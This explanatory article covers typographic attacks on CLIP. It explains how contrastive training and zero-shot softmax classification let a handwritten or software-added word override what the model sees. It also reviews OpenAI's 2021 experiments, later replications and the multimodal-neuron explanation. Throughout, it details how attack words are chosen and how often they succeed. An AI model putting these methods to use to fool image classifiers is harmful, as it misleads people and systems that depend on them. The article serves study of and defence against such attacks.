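# Typographic attacks on CLIP: how a written label changes what a contrastive vision model sees

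## How does CLIP classify an image, and what is a typographic attack?

In March 2021, researchers at OpenAI reported that they had photographed a Granny Smith apple with a paper label reading "iPod" on it and shown the picture to CLIP, a vision model the company had released two months earlier. CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) calls this kind of trick a typographic attack.

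CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks, one for pictures and one for text, which OpenAI trained together to match images with their captions. Engineers have since built image search, automatic labelling and parts of other AI systems on CLIP and its relatives. A scrap of paper with writing on it can change such a model's answer because of how the model was trained and how it turns a comparison between a picture and a few sentences into a percentage.

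### Training on images and captions

The two networks are encoders. The image encoder turns a picture into an embedding, which is a vector (a list of numbers). The text encoder turns a piece of writing into an embedding of the same length, between 512 and 1,024 numbers in the versions OpenAI released. Because the lengths match, CLIP can compare a picture directly with a sentence. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

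OpenAI trained the encoders on 400 million image-text pairs from the web (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). The texts are what people had written to go with their pictures. The paper gives the example "Pepper the aussie pup". The training data has no fixed list of categories.

Training proceeds in batches. Take a batch of $N$ pairs, and let $x_i$ be the embedding of the $i$-th image and $y_i$ the embedding of its caption, both scaled to length 1 so that the dot product $x_i \cdot y_j$ equals their cosine similarity. The loss, the quantity that training pushes down, then has the following form, which Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, write out:

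$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_j}}+\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{t\,x_j\cdot y_i}}\right)$$

For a single image, the numerator of the first fraction grows with the similarity between the image and its own caption. The denominator adds up the same quantity over all $N$ captions in the batch, so the fraction can be read as the probability of picking the right caption out of $N$. The negative logarithm turns a probability near 1 into a loss near 0, and a small probability into a large loss. The second fraction does the same for a single caption and $N$ images. The factor $1/2N$ averages over all $2N$ choices. Training adjusts the scale $t$ along with the encoders, and a larger $t$ makes a given gap in similarity affect the probabilities more.

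OpenAI trained CLIP on batches of 32,768 image-caption pairs. Each batch produces a grid of slightly more than a billion similarities, of which only the 32,768 on the diagonal belong to true pairs. The loss treats all the others as mismatches, even though two photographs of dogs may well fit each other's captions.

The formula doesn't restrict how the image encoder finds the right caption, so any feature that helps will lower the loss. Fur and ears help with the caption "Pepper the aussie pup", and if the dog in the photograph wore a tag with "Pepper" on it, the letters would help too.

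SigLIP, the model that Zhai and colleagues trained at Google DeepMind, belongs to the same family but has a different loss. Instead of choosing one caption out of $N$, it makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each of the $N^2$ combinations:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-z_{ij}(t\,x_i\cdot y_j+b)}}$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is 1 for a true pair and −1 for any other. The bias $b$ is a learned number that starts at −10, which gives a pair with cosine 0 an initial match probability of about 1 in 22,000. Most pairs in a batch are mismatched, so without the bias, the first training steps would be large corrections that teach the model that most pairs do not match. Below, "contrastive models" includes both CLIP and SigLIP.

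### What the model names mean

CLIP's image encoder is either a ResNet or a vision transformer (ViT). A ResNet is a convolutional network, which passes small filters across the picture in successive layers. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced the ViT in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. A ViT cuts the picture into square patches, turns each patch into a vector and adds information about its position. It then feeds the sequence to a transformer, the architecture behind language models, with patches in place of words.

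A vision transformer's name gives its size and the width of its patches. In ViT-L-14 (or ViT-L/14), the L means "Large", which in the original design was 24 layers and about 307 million parameters. The 14 means that each patch is 14 pixels wide, so an input of 224 by 224 pixels gives 16 × 16 = 256 patches. ViT-B-32 has the "Base" size, with 12 layers, and its 32-pixel patches divide the same input into 49. A paper label 100 pixels wide would stretch across about seven patches in the first model and three in the second. RN50x4, which Goh and colleagues mostly studied, is a ResNet-50 scaled up about fourfold.

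### Zero-shot classification

A conventional image classifier has a fixed set of classes, whereas CLIP uses whatever classes a user writes down. This is called zero-shot classification because CLIP needs no further training to use them.

1. The user writes a list of candidate labels, such as "apple" and "iPod".
2. Each candidate goes into a prompt template, for example "a photo of a ...", so that the text encoder receives something shaped like a caption and not a bare noun.
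3. The text encoder produces an embedding for each sentence. This has to happen only once per list, however many pictures follow.
4. The image encoder produces an embedding of the photograph, and the program computes its cosine similarity $s_k$ with each sentence $k$.
5. The program multiplies every similarity by the learned scale $t$ and applies the softmax, which turns the results into probabilities that add up to 1:

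$$P(k)=\frac{e^{t\,s_k}}{\sum_{l}e^{t\,s_l}}$$

This is the first fraction of the training loss again, with the user's candidates in place of the captions in the batch.

OpenAI capped $t$ at 100 during training. The documentation page *zero shot classification* of OpenCLIP, an open-source implementation, gives a starting value of 1/0.07 (about 14) and a typical value of about 100 after training.

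People usually apply a softmax over the candidates with SigLIP too, as *BiCLIP* (2026) notes, even though its loss scores each pair separately and the model could in principle reject every candidate. The bias $b$ adds the same amount to every candidate's score, so it cancels out in the softmax, and the answer no longer reflects what SigLIP learned about "none of these".

A linear probe is another common way to get a classifier out of CLIP. To train one, researchers freeze the image encoder and fit a simple linear classifier to its features, using labelled images. The classifier has a set of weights for each class and picks the class with the highest weighted sum. Zero-shot classification uses similar arithmetic, with the embedding of "a photo of an apple" serving as the weights. But a probe's weights stay fixed after training, and it does not use the text encoder, so "iPod" is only an arbitrary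 class label. This makes probes a useful check on typographic attacks. If a written word also misleads a probe, the problem must already be present in the image features, and a match between the word on the paper and the same word in the candidate list cannot explain it.

### The apple in numbers

The following figures are invented, but the arithmetic is the real one. Suppose there are two candidates and the scale is 100.

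| Candidate | Cosine, bare apple | Probability | Cosine, apple with label | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a photo of an apple" | 0.26 | 98% | 0.25 | 2% |
| "a photo of an iPod" | 0.22 | 2% | 0.29 | 98% |

For the bare apple, the scaled scores are 26 and 22, so the softmax gives "apple" a probability of $e^{26}/(e^{26}+e^{22}) = 1/(1+e^{-4})$, or 98.2%. With the label on, the scores are 25 and 29, and the probability of "apple" falls to 1.8%.

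Low cosines are normal in these models, even when the caption fits the image. Embeddings of images and texts sit in separate regions of the space, which *BiCLIP* and others call a modality gap, so even good matches have cosines far below 1, and the cosines vary only within a narrow range. The invented label moves the photograph's embedding about four degrees closer to the "iPod" sentence and half a degree further from the "apple" sentence.

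Such a small change can reverse a confident answer because the softmax depends only on differences between similarities, and the scale multiplies those differences. At a scale of 100, each extra hundredth of cosine similarity multiplies the odds by $e$, about 2.7, so a lead of less than 0.05 gives odds of 100 to 1. At the starting scale of about 14, the bare apple would have scored 64% instead of 98%. A 98% score for "iPod" is therefore poor evidence that the model no longer detects the apple. On these numbers, the photograph fits "apple" almost as well as it did before, but "iPod" now fits better.

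The result also depends on the other options on the list. If "pear", with an (equally invented) cosine of 0.21, replaces "iPod", the photograph with the label comes out as 98% apple, although its embedding has not changed. If the only options were "apple" and "iPod", CLIP would have to classify a photograph of a chair as one or the other, and the two probabilities would still add up to 100%. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* acknowledges that a zero-shot classifier can only pick from the concepts it is given. The list did not include "an apple with a note on it", and some of the later dispute over whether "iPod" is a mistake depends on that omission.

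### What makes an attack typographic

A typographic attack places readable, misleading text in an image or on an object so that a model gives the wrong answer. This text is the attack word, here "iPod". In a photographed attack, the attacker writes the word on a real label and photographs the scene, while in a synthetic attack, the attacker adds it to the image file with software.

Researchers had been fooling image classifiers for years before typographic attacks, mostly by other means. The classic adversarial example is a picture altered too slightly for a person to notice. The attacker starts with a picture $x$ and a wrong answer $\hat{y}$, then looks for an altered picture $\hat{x}$ that maximizes the classifier's $\log P(\hat{y}\mid\hat{x})$ without changing any pixel value by more than a small amount $\varepsilon$. The standard method computes how the output responds to each pixel and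 adjusts the picture step by step, which requires access to the model's internals.

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, gave up on invisibility. They optimised a small colourful sticker so that it would make a classifier report "toaster" in any scene. Where $A(p,x,l,r)$ is the picture $x$ with the patch $p$ pasted in at location $l$, after a rotation or resizing $r$, they searched for

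$$\hat{p}=\arg\max_{p}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,l,r}\left[\log P(\hat{y}\mid A(p,x,l,r))\right]$$

that is, the patch that works best on average over many pictures, places, angles and sizes. They printed the result and laid it on a table next to a banana. VGG16, a standard image classifier, had reported "banana" with 97% confidence; with the sticker in view it reported "toaster" with 99%. They also trained a patch on four models and tried it on a fifth that they had not used in training, so an attacker can do without access to the exact target. But the attacker still needs some models to optimise against, and a fair amount of computing.

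As a control, Brown and colleagues pasted in an ordinary picture of a toaster, which was much less effective than the optimised patch at the same size. A handwritten label is more like that picture than the patch, because it represents the wrong answer but hasn't been optimised to fool the model. It can still fool CLIP, because the model has learned to connect written words with the things they name. OpenAI also compared the attack with the patch when it announced the findings, and remarked that the new attack "requires no more technology than pen and paper".

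Goh and colleagues describe typographic attacks as both weaker and stronger than earlier kinds. They are weaker because they only work on models that respond to the meaning of written words, an ability Goh and colleagues tie to "multimodal neurons", units that respond to a concept in photographs, drawings and writing alike. Labelling an apple "iPod" should not make a classifier without that ability call it an iPod. The attacks are stronger because anyone who can write can carry one out, without the model's weights or any computation. An attacker may still search for words that work especially well, as Goh and colleagues did for some of their tests. The attacker does need a decent guess at the candidate labels, since the written word "iPod" can only determine the model's answer if "iPod", or something close to it, is among them.

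## What did OpenAI's 2021 experiments show?

Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, was the first person at OpenAI to notice that the model was learning to read. After the team discovered that CLIP used written words to classify images, he proposed typographic attacks as a research direction. Goh and colleagues record this in the author contributions to their article, which the online journal Distill published on 4 March 2021. Chelsea Voss confirmed that the attacks worked on linear probes and zero-shot classifiers, then proposed and found attacks that worked on real objects in front of a camera.

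The researchers knew about the weakness when they started and wanted to see how far an attacker could exploit it. They chose attack words that worked well, which affects how to read their success rates.

### The labelled apple

The researchers tested CLIP on physical objects by putting incorrect handwritten labels on several common items. The labels often changed CLIP's answers. The famous pair of pictures shows a Granny Smith apple on its own and the same kind of apple with a handwritten "iPod" note. Gizmodo reported that CLIP was more confident in its answer with the note than without it.

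Both photographs are online, so anyone can repeat the test. AutoGluon's *Zero-Shot Image Classification with CLIP*, a tutorial for a machine-learning library, includes a run on OpenAI's two pictures with six candidate labels:

| Candidate label | Apple alone | Apple with "iPod" note |
|---|---|---|
| Granny Smith | 99.85% | 2.43% |
| iPod | 0.13% | 97.56% |
| dough | 0.009% | 0.005% |
| toaster | 0.007% | 0.003% |
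| pizza | 0.004% | below 0.001% |
| library | 0.002% | below 0.001% |

These percentages come from AutoGluon's run and would change with another version of CLIP or another list of candidates. In this run, the model gave its top answer a slightly lower probability with the note than without it, whereas Gizmodo reported the opposite for OpenAI's own result. But the note reversed the answer just as clearly, moving the odds from about 800 to 1 in favour of "Granny Smith" to about 40 to 1 in favour of "iPod", a factor of roughly 32,000. At the usual scale of 100, the difference between the two cosine similarities has to shift by only 0.10 to produce this change, slightly more than the 0.08 in the invented example above.

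Apple makes the iPod, but that connection can't account for much of the result unless it also makes the written word more effective. A model trained on web captions has presumably seen the two words together many times, so the note might only strengthen an existing link. AutoGluon's numbers contain a hint of this link, since "iPod" was the strongest of the five wrong answers even for the apple without a note, about 14 times as probable as "dough". But that ratio is tiny compared with a factor of 32,000.

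Other words and objects are better evidence against the brand explanation. OpenAI's researchers attached several different labels to the apple, and CLIP went by the label every time, according to VICE's *ultra sophisticated computer vision defeated by pen and paper* (which misreports the famous label as "iPad"). OpenAI also drew dollar signs over pictures of a poodle, a chainsaw, horse chestnuts and a vaulted ceiling. VICE reports that CLIP classified all of them as piggy banks, even though none shares a brand with a piggy bank.

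OpenAI presented the photographed labels under the heading "Attacks in the wild", which only means that the text was on a physical object rather than added to an image file. The researchers wrote the labels and took the pictures themselves.

### Writing on a thousand images

A handful of photographs can't show how often an attack works. Goh and colleagues acknowledge this, calling the photographs a proof of concept and writing that "Duct tape and markers don't scale." They therefore built an automated, synthetic attack on pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. They tested it on RN50x4, a mid-sized version of CLIP.

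The researchers used software to write the attack word onto each picture eight times, in a consistent font and at the same eight arbitrarily chosen positions. They counted an attack as a success if the target class became the model's top answer, unless the model had already put the clean picture in that class.

One of OpenAI's examples is a photograph of a chihuahua. Without any text, CLIP's top answer was "Chihuahua", at only 17.5%. "Miniature Pinscher" followed at 14.3% and "French Bulldog" at 7.3%, and the next six answers were also dog breeds. With "pizza" written across the picture eight times, "pizza" became the top answer at 83.7% and "Chihuahua" fell to 1.5%. The other answers included pretzel at 2%, broccoli at 1.2%, hot dog at 0.6% and spatula at 0.4%. The word seems to have shifted CLIP's answers towards food in general, and most strongly towards pizza.

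The same thing happened, less clearly, to a meerkat with "iPod" written over it eight times. CLIP gave "iPod" 95.5%. The lower-ranked answers were a mix of animals and gadgets, with weasel at 0.5%, remote control and hamster at 0.4% each, and meerkat at 0.2%.

The chihuahua was an easy target in one respect, because CLIP gave dogs a high total probability but split it among many breeds. "Pizza" only had to overtake a top answer of 17.5%. Such splits can't be rare with 1,000 classes, many of them similar. If the list had a single "dog" entry, the label would have to overtake a higher probability.

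The researchers looked for effective words in two ways. They searched CLIP's neurons by hand for ones that seemed sensitive to particular pieces of text, which gave them attacks for "piggy bank", "waste container" and "Siamese cat". They also ran a brute-force search through all the ImageNet class names for short ones that worked as attacks by themselves, and found "rifle", "pizza", "radio", "iPod", "shark" and "library".

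They then measured success rates on 1,000 ImageNet validation images, of which the model classified 74.2% correctly before any attack. Against a linear probe, four of the attacks had these results:

| Target class | Text written on the image | Share of pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| waste container | trash | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| great white shark | shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| Siamese cat | meow | 8.44% | 46.5% |
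| piggy bank | $$$ | 6.99% | 36.4% |

The share of pixels is an average, and it counts a pixel as changed however small the change was.

These results matter more than the apple for understanding the attack, because the probe has no access to the words "waste container", only weights learned from photographs of bins. When "trash" on a picture of something else produces that class 95.4% of the time, the word must have changed the image features much as a bin would. Three of the four attack texts don't occur in the name of the target class. "Meow" is a sound cats make, and the dollar signs work through a neuron that responds to both pictures and text related to money.

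The text covering up important parts of the picture probably doesn't explain these results. Covering up a dog might make a classifier give a wrong answer, but it wouldn't be expected to produce the same wrong answer, out of 1,000 possible answers, for nearly every picture. The four attacks also changed similar numbers of pixels but had very different success rates. With 1,000 images, the sampling error is about three percentage points either way for the dollar signs and less than two for "trash", so chance can't explain the differences between them.

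The 36.4% success rate counts only images that the model gave the target label after the attack. A picture of a dog that came out as "doormat" would count as a failure, even though the model had stopped recognising the dog. The 1,000 images also included the quarter that the model had already got wrong, and changing one of those wrong answers to the target label counted as a success. The rate is therefore not the share of correct answers that the dollar signs changed, and the model did not necessarily name the object in the other 63.6% of images.

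Goh and colleagues report that their best attacks succeeded 97% of the time while changing about 7% of the pixels. None of the four rows above reaches that rate, and the closest is "trash", with a 95.4% success rate and 7.59% of the pixels changed. The 97% presumably comes from one of the class-name attacks or from the zero-shot tests, which Voss also ran, and it would be wrong to quote it as the result for "trash" or as the typical rate for a written label.

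The typical success rate is hard to estimate because the researchers selected the words for their effect, and the class-name search kept the best of a large number of attempts. An average over all 1,000 class names could be far lower. Repeating the word eight times must also help, and a paper label on an apple carries it only once. Success varied even among the selected attacks. With dollar signs added, the model assigned the label "piggy bank" to every picture that VICE described, but the dollar signs worked on little more than a third of the 1,000 images. The poodle and chainsaw examples alone therefore make the attack look much more reliable than it was.

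Goh and colleagues call their results competitive with those of Brown and colleagues' adversarial patch, while noting that the two teams attacked different models. The comparison is fair within that limit, and it is striking that a common English word can do about as well as a computer-optimised pattern. But the table covers synthetic attacks with eight copies of a word, while most of the publicity was about a single handwritten note. The experiments showed that the note could work but not how often such notes succeed, and other researchers later had to collect photographs of labelled objects to measure that.

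### The first repetitions

OpenAI released the weights of RN50x4 with its announcement, and outsiders soon began testing CLIP with their own labels. Within days, Stanislav Fort described one such test in *Pixels still beat text*. He wrote class names on paper by hand, cropped images of them and pasted these "stickers" onto pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs in ten classes. The attack was synthetic because he combined the words and pictures in software.

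CLIP classified 87.37% of Fort's 10,000 test images correctly without stickers. When Fort added a sticker with the correct class name to each image, CLIP classified all 10,000 correctly. For example, it had classified one frog as a bird, but classified it correctly once the image had a "FROG" sticker.

The perfect score is strong evidence that CLIP can read handwriting, but it doesn't show much about how the picture affected the answer, because a system that read only the sticker would also have scored 100%. For wrong labels, Fort gave examples but didn't report how often the label changed the answer. A "BIRD" sticker on a dog produced "bird", while a "TRUCK" sticker on a cat left some probability on "cat".

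Fort also found that a conventional adversarial attack, which makes tiny changes to the pixels, could override a sticker, usually within 100 steps of optimisation. In one case, a "DEER" sticker had made CLIP classify a bird as a deer, and a barely visible change to the whole image switched the classification to automobile with 98% confidence. When Fort changed only the area outside the sticker, the confidence still reached 96%. Changes of the same strength inside the sticker had much less effect and often failed to alter the classification. Fort thought the sticker's small area might be the reason.

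In one of those failures, Fort took a picture of a bird with a misleading sticker and changed only the sticker's pixels, aiming for the answer "ship". CLIP's top answer remained the word on the sticker, but the probability of "bird" went up. Fort thought he had damaged the model's ability to read the sticker, which reduced the sticker's influence on the answer. If he is right, the features carried evidence of the bird all along, but the word outweighed it. This fits how softmax works, since a label can win by a wide margin while the object's own similarity score hardly changes. However, Fort based this interpretation on a few examples and did not test it separately.

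Noever and Noever (2021), in *Reading Isn't Believing*, tried a much wider range of words and pictures later the same month. They used the 1,000 ImageNet classes as candidates and compared CLIP with ResNeXt, an image classifier that has not learned to connect written words with objects. Some of their examples were:

| Picture | Added text | CLIP's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Granny Smith apple | "bee" | bee, with over 98% |
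| Granny Smith apple | "beetle" | bee |
| Model T car | "bike", small | the car, with less confidence |
| Model T car | "mountain bike" or "oxcart", larger | the written word |
| purse | "bag" | purse |
| empty crossword puzzle | "meat loaf" | meat loaf |
| garden spider | words in the manner of *Charlotte's Web* | garden spider, with 81% |

A brand association can't explain the result in the first row, because no company links apples and bees. The effect also occurred in reverse, with an apple label on a bee.

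"Beetle" was not one of the candidates, and CLIP chose "bee", which Noever and Noever describe as a near match from the model's own vocabulary. But ImageNet's classes include several kinds of beetle, such as the dung beetle and the ground beetle, which would have been closer in meaning, so spelling may have mattered more than meaning here. Misspelling a label could also make the attack fail. When Noever and Noever wrote "Grannie" instead of "Granny", CLIP classified the picture by its content rather than its label. Misspelled labels still misled it about a stylised golf ball, however, and these examples are too few to show which outcome is typical.

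Larger text was more effective, but the Model T example doesn't isolate the effect of size. "Mountain bike" was larger than "bike" and, unlike "bike", was an exact class name, so either difference could have decided the result. The purse example suggests that matching a class name matters. The model answered with the label when it was "sleeping bag", "punching bag" or "plastic bag", but it still answered "purse" when the label was just "bag", which matched no class exactly.

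Clutter also weakened the attack. The label "meat loaf" easily changed CLIP's answer for an empty crossword, but once Noever and Noever filled the background with other words, the label had to be dominant in size to do so. On a picture of a keyboard, "SPACE BAR" in capitals made CLIP more confident of the correct answer, "space bar", but when the letters looked like the ordinary keys around them, CLIP went back to identifying the whole keyboard. In at least one case, black letters changed the answer and red ones did not. Capital letters and decorated fonts made no significant difference to the effect of labels on the Model T.

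CLIP sometimes answered according to the picture rather than the text. It recognised the garden spider despite the words in the image, and in a set of street signs it named the object instead of the text. Noever and Noever also built the word "alphabet" out of letters filled with pictures of spider webs, and CLIP answered "spider web". A label changed the answer more easily when the picture was ambiguous. CLIP had little confidence in its answer for a tilted horizontal bar, and the word "joystick" was enough to determine its answer.

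For comparison, ResNeXt was shown a drawing of the word "spider" decorated with webs. It gave answers such as "sunglass" and "loupe" with low confidence, apparently because parts of the letters have those shapes, as expected of a classifier that treats writing only as shapes. This supports Goh and colleagues' claim that the attack depends on a model's ability to connect words with things.

All of these replications rest on single examples. Noever and Noever built each picture to try out an idea and did not count how often a given change worked across a set of pictures. Their summary, that CLIP tends to "read first, look later", fits most of their examples, but the spider and the street signs are exceptions, and the examples can't show how common such exceptions are.

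OpenAI's explanation, that CLIP's text transformer dominates its convolutional image network, is weaker than its observations, because the text transformer receives only the candidate labels and never processes writing in a photograph. The word on the apple passes through the image encoder together with the apple, so whatever connects the written word "trash" with the appearance of a bin has to be inside the image encoder.

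## Do multimodal neurons explain why the label works?

Goh and colleagues thought that a label works because the written word activates a multimodal neuron that a photograph of the named thing would also activate. The word "trash", for example, would activate a neuron that also responds to the look of a bin. These neurons exist, and the researchers used them to choose attack words that worked. It is less clear how much of the attack's effect depends on the neurons.

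### From Halle Berry to Spider-Man

The idea of a multimodal neuron comes from neuroscience. In 2005, Quiroga and colleagues reported electrode recordings of neurons in the human brain that responded to particular people. One neuron responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, to sketches of her and to her written name, but not to other names. A neuron tuned to visual shape could not do this, since the letters of a name look nothing like a face.

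Gabriel Goh and Michael Petrov found a similar unit, neuron 244, in the penultimate layer of RN50x4. An artificial neuron computes a single number, its activation, from the outputs of the layer before it, and it "fires" when that number is high. Neuron 244 fires for photographs of spiders and of Spider-Man in costume, for comics and spider-themed icons, and for an image of the word "spider". The researchers compared it with a neuron from Inception v1, an older image classifier, that responds to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text.

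"Multimodal" is slightly misleading here, because these neurons are in the image encoder. The word "spider" reaches neuron 244 as pixels, just as the photograph does.

The neurons also respond to more than the subjects they are named after. The Spider-Man neuron responds to other heroes and villains from the same films, and a Donald Trump neuron fires weakly for Mike Pence. CLIP represents most of the people it can recognise with combinations of neurons rather than a dedicated one. Goh and colleagues therefore compare the neurons to topics, which cover a main subject and whatever usually appears with it.

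### How the researchers found the neurons

The researchers used three methods to find out what each neuron responds to. The first, feature visualisation, repeatedly adjusts the pixels of an image to increase one neuron's activation. A neuron that responds to faces, logos and words can produce an image that mixes all three, so they added a term that steers the image towards one theme at a time. They also ran a large collection of images through the model and looked at which ones activated each neuron most. Finally, they rendered English words as images and recorded which words produced the highest activations.

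All three methods focus on a neuron's strongest responses, which can make it look more selective than it is. For a few neurons, the researchers therefore hand-sorted images from across the whole range of activations, including about 650 for the Trump neuron. Of the images that activated it by more than 30 standard deviations, over 90% related to Trump. A very high activation is therefore good evidence that an image relates to him, but these figures don't measure how many pictures of him leave the neuron inactive.

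Goh and colleagues examined a sample of 50 of the roughly 2,560 neurons in the final convolutional layer to estimate how common interpretable neurons are. They judged 76% interpretable, with a 95% confidence interval of 64% to 88%. Another 18% were polysemantic, responding to several unrelated things that each made sense separately. They could not interpret the remaining 6%.

The 76% is the share of neurons for which the researchers could tell what the neuron responds to, whether or not it was multimodal. A neuron that fires for yellow objects but never for the word "yellow" would still count as interpretable.

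### How dollar signs become a piggy bank

The clearest example of the account is neuron 1330, which OpenAI calls the finance neuron. It responds to piggy banks and to the string "$$$", as well as to words such as "price" and "cheap". With a linear probe as the classifier, the attack on the poodle would work like this:

1. The image encoder processes a picture of a poodle with dollar signs drawn over it. The poodle activates neurons related to dogs, and the dollar signs activate neuron 1330.
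2. Piggy banks in the probe's training photographs also activated neuron 1330, so the probe gives that neuron a positive weight for "piggy bank".
3. The dollar signs therefore raise the score for "piggy bank", although the picture contains no piggy bank.
4. If the increase is larger than the lead that "poodle" had, the top answer changes.

Goh and colleagues made the weights easier to inspect by training a sparse probe that uses only three neurons per class on average. Its top five predictions included the correct class for 56.4% of images, which is low by modern standards but surprisingly high for a classifier with so few weights.

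Zero-shot classification has no trained probe, so the weights must come from the candidate label. Goh and colleagues approximate the logit, the score that goes into the softmax, as

$$\text{logit}=\frac{x_{\text{img}}^{\top}\,W\,x_{\text{text}}}{\lVert x_{\text{img}}\rVert\,\lVert x_{\text{text}}\rVert}$$

Here $x_{\text{img}}$ is the list of neuron activations in the penultimate layer, $x_{\text{text}}$ is the text embedding of a candidate and $W$ is a matrix that stays fixed after training. Multiplying $W$ by the text embedding gives a list of weights $w$, one for each neuron, and the numerator becomes

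$$x_{\text{img}}^{\top}\,W\,x_{\text{text}}=\sum_k a_k\,w_k$$

where $a_k$ is the activation of neuron $k$. Neuron 1330 contributes the single term $a_{1330}\,w_{1330}$. The sentence "a photo of a piggy bank" determines the weight, and the picture determines the activation.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "poodle" leads "piggy bank" by 6 in the numerator and that neuron 1330's weight is 0.5 higher for "piggy bank" than for "poodle". If no other neuron changes and the text embeddings have the same length, neuron 1330's activation has to rise by more than 12 to reverse the answer. The answer can change without the neurons that respond to the poodle becoming less active. Dividing by the length of $x_{\text{img}}$ doesn't affect which candidate wins, because it divides every candidate's score by the same number.

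The formula leaves out CLIP's attention step, which may matter for labels. The last convolutional layer produces activations for each position in the picture, and the attention step combines them, giving some positions more weight than others. Goh and colleagues call their simplification "somewhat extreme". It would be accurate if all positions looked alike, but an apple with a note on it looks very different from one position to another. Text could gain influence by attracting more of the attention weight, and the formula would not capture this.

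The researchers checked the formula with an intervention. They used the formula to find which neurons contribute to emotion words such as "jealous" and "bored", then gave CLIP a blank image and artificially raised the activation of the top neuron for each word. The score for that word went up. This is good evidence for the last part of the account, that an active neuron raises the score of a matching sentence, but the researchers tested emotion words, not words used in attacks.

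### Evidence from written words

If the image encoder represents the meaning of written words, images of related words should produce similar activations. Goh and colleagues tested this using "image-based word embeddings". They rendered a word as an image, recorded the neurons' activations and subtracted the average over images of 10,000 English words. The subtraction reduces the effect of the format all these images share, black letters on a white background. Without it, "Terrorism" and "Muslim" have a cosine similarity of about 0.98, mostly because of that format.

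They then listed the nearest neighbours of several words and compared them with those from an older set of embeddings that Collobert and colleagues had trained on text alone:

| Word | Some nearest neighbours, text only | Some nearest neighbours, CLIP's image encoder |
|---|---|---|
| France | Austria, Belgium, Germany, Italy | French, Francis, Paris, Les, Des, Pairs |
| Jesus | God, Sati, Christ, Satan | Christ, God, Bible, Gods, Praise |
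| Xbox | Amiga, Playstation, Msx, Ipod | Gaming, Nintendo, Playstation, Box, Lightbox |

The encoder seems to mix meaning with spelling. "Bible" and "Nintendo" are close to "Jesus" and "Xbox" in meaning but not in spelling, so it has learned more than letter shapes. But "Pairs" has little to do with France and probably made the list because it looks like "Paris", and "Lightbox" shares three letters with "Xbox". Even after the subtraction, "Terrorist" had a similarity of 0.52 with "Muslims", which the researchers report as evidence of bias in the model.

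These lists compare written words only with other written words. They show that the encoder groups words partly by meaning, but they don't show that the word "spider" and a photograph of a spider produce similar activations, which the account depends on.

The attacks that the researchers derived from neurons are better evidence, because an explanation that leads to new attacks deserves more credit than one fitted to known attacks afterwards. The "trash" attack, for example, came from a neuron that responded to waste containers and to the words "trash", "waste" and "garbage".

 

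The evidence would be stronger if Goh and colleagues had compared the words they chose by examining neurons with words chosen another way. Writing "kitten" on a picture might make CLIP classify it as "Siamese cat" just as often as writing "meow" does, whether or not "kitten" was chosen from a neuron. They also don't report how many of the words chosen from neurons failed. Any encoder that represents the meaning of writing should connect "trash" with bins, however it represents that meaning.

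### What the account leaves open

The researchers found "iPod", "pizza" and the other words by searching through class names, without using a neuron to predict them, so these words don't support the neuron account in the way that "trash" does.

Some of the neurons also respond to spelling. One detects strings that resemble "-ing", and it seems to activate less the more letters one would have to change to get "-ing". It also responds to rotated text and to different font sizes. Another neuron responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, which have little in common except their first letters. Goh and colleagues suspect that the purely typographic neurons help the model represent text it can't fully read. Such neurons could explain why CLIP classified an apple as "bee" when Noever and Noever wrote "beetle" on it, a result we would not expect from a neuron for the concept of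 a beetle.

A CLIP neuron for positive feelings responds to "Merci", "Danke" and "Gracias" as well as "Thank You", but the researchers found no case in which CLIP connected a word in a non-Latin script with its meaning. It recognised Chinese or Arabic script only well enough to activate neurons for the matching region. If this holds generally and multimodal neurons explain why the label works, the Japanese word for "pizza" on a chihuahua should make the picture look more Japanese to the model and no more like a pizza.

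CLIP can also recognise things for which nobody has found a neuron. OpenAI reports that the model could often identify a photograph as coming from San Francisco, and sometimes identify the neighbourhood, yet the team found no San Francisco neuron and no obvious combination of neurons for "California" and "city". They believe the information lies in a direction (a pattern of activation across many neurons) or in something more complicated. The meaning of a written word could be stored in the same way.

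The largest gap in this explanation is the lack of causal evidence. OpenAI describes the piggy-bank attack as "forcing the finance neuron to fire", but the researchers did this by drawing dollar signs, which presumably changed many other neurons too. Neuron 1330 responds to both inputs, but it could account for all of the attack, a small part of it or almost none. A direct test would hold neuron 1330 at its normal level, draw the dollar signs again and count how many pictures CLIP still labels as piggy banks. Goh and colleagues do not report such a test.

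### Tests on single neurons

Later researchers mostly worked with vision transformers, where "neuron" means something slightly different. A vision transformer alternates between attention heads, which move information between patches of the image, and MLP blocks, which process each patch separately and contain the neurons. An extra vector, the class token, collects information from the patches and becomes the image embedding. Results for these neurons therefore don't necessarily apply to the final layer of a ResNet.

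Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, studied how such neurons affect the output. A neuron's direct contribution to the embedding is negligible, so they added up what it contributes through all the later attention heads. For neuron $n$ and image $I$, this contribution is approximately

$$\phi_n(I)\approx x_n(I)\,r_n+b_n$$

where $r_n$ is a fixed direction in the space that images and texts share, $x_n(I)$ is a number that depends on the image and $b_n$ is a constant. The part that varies with the image changes a candidate's score in proportion to $x_n(I)$ times the dot product of $r_n$ and the text embedding. This has the same form as the finance neuron's term in the ResNet, a strength set by the picture times a weight set by the sentence. Replacing the contributions of all the neurons in a layer with this approximation hardly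 changed accuracy on ImageNet, so this part of Goh and colleagues' account seems to hold for transformers as well.

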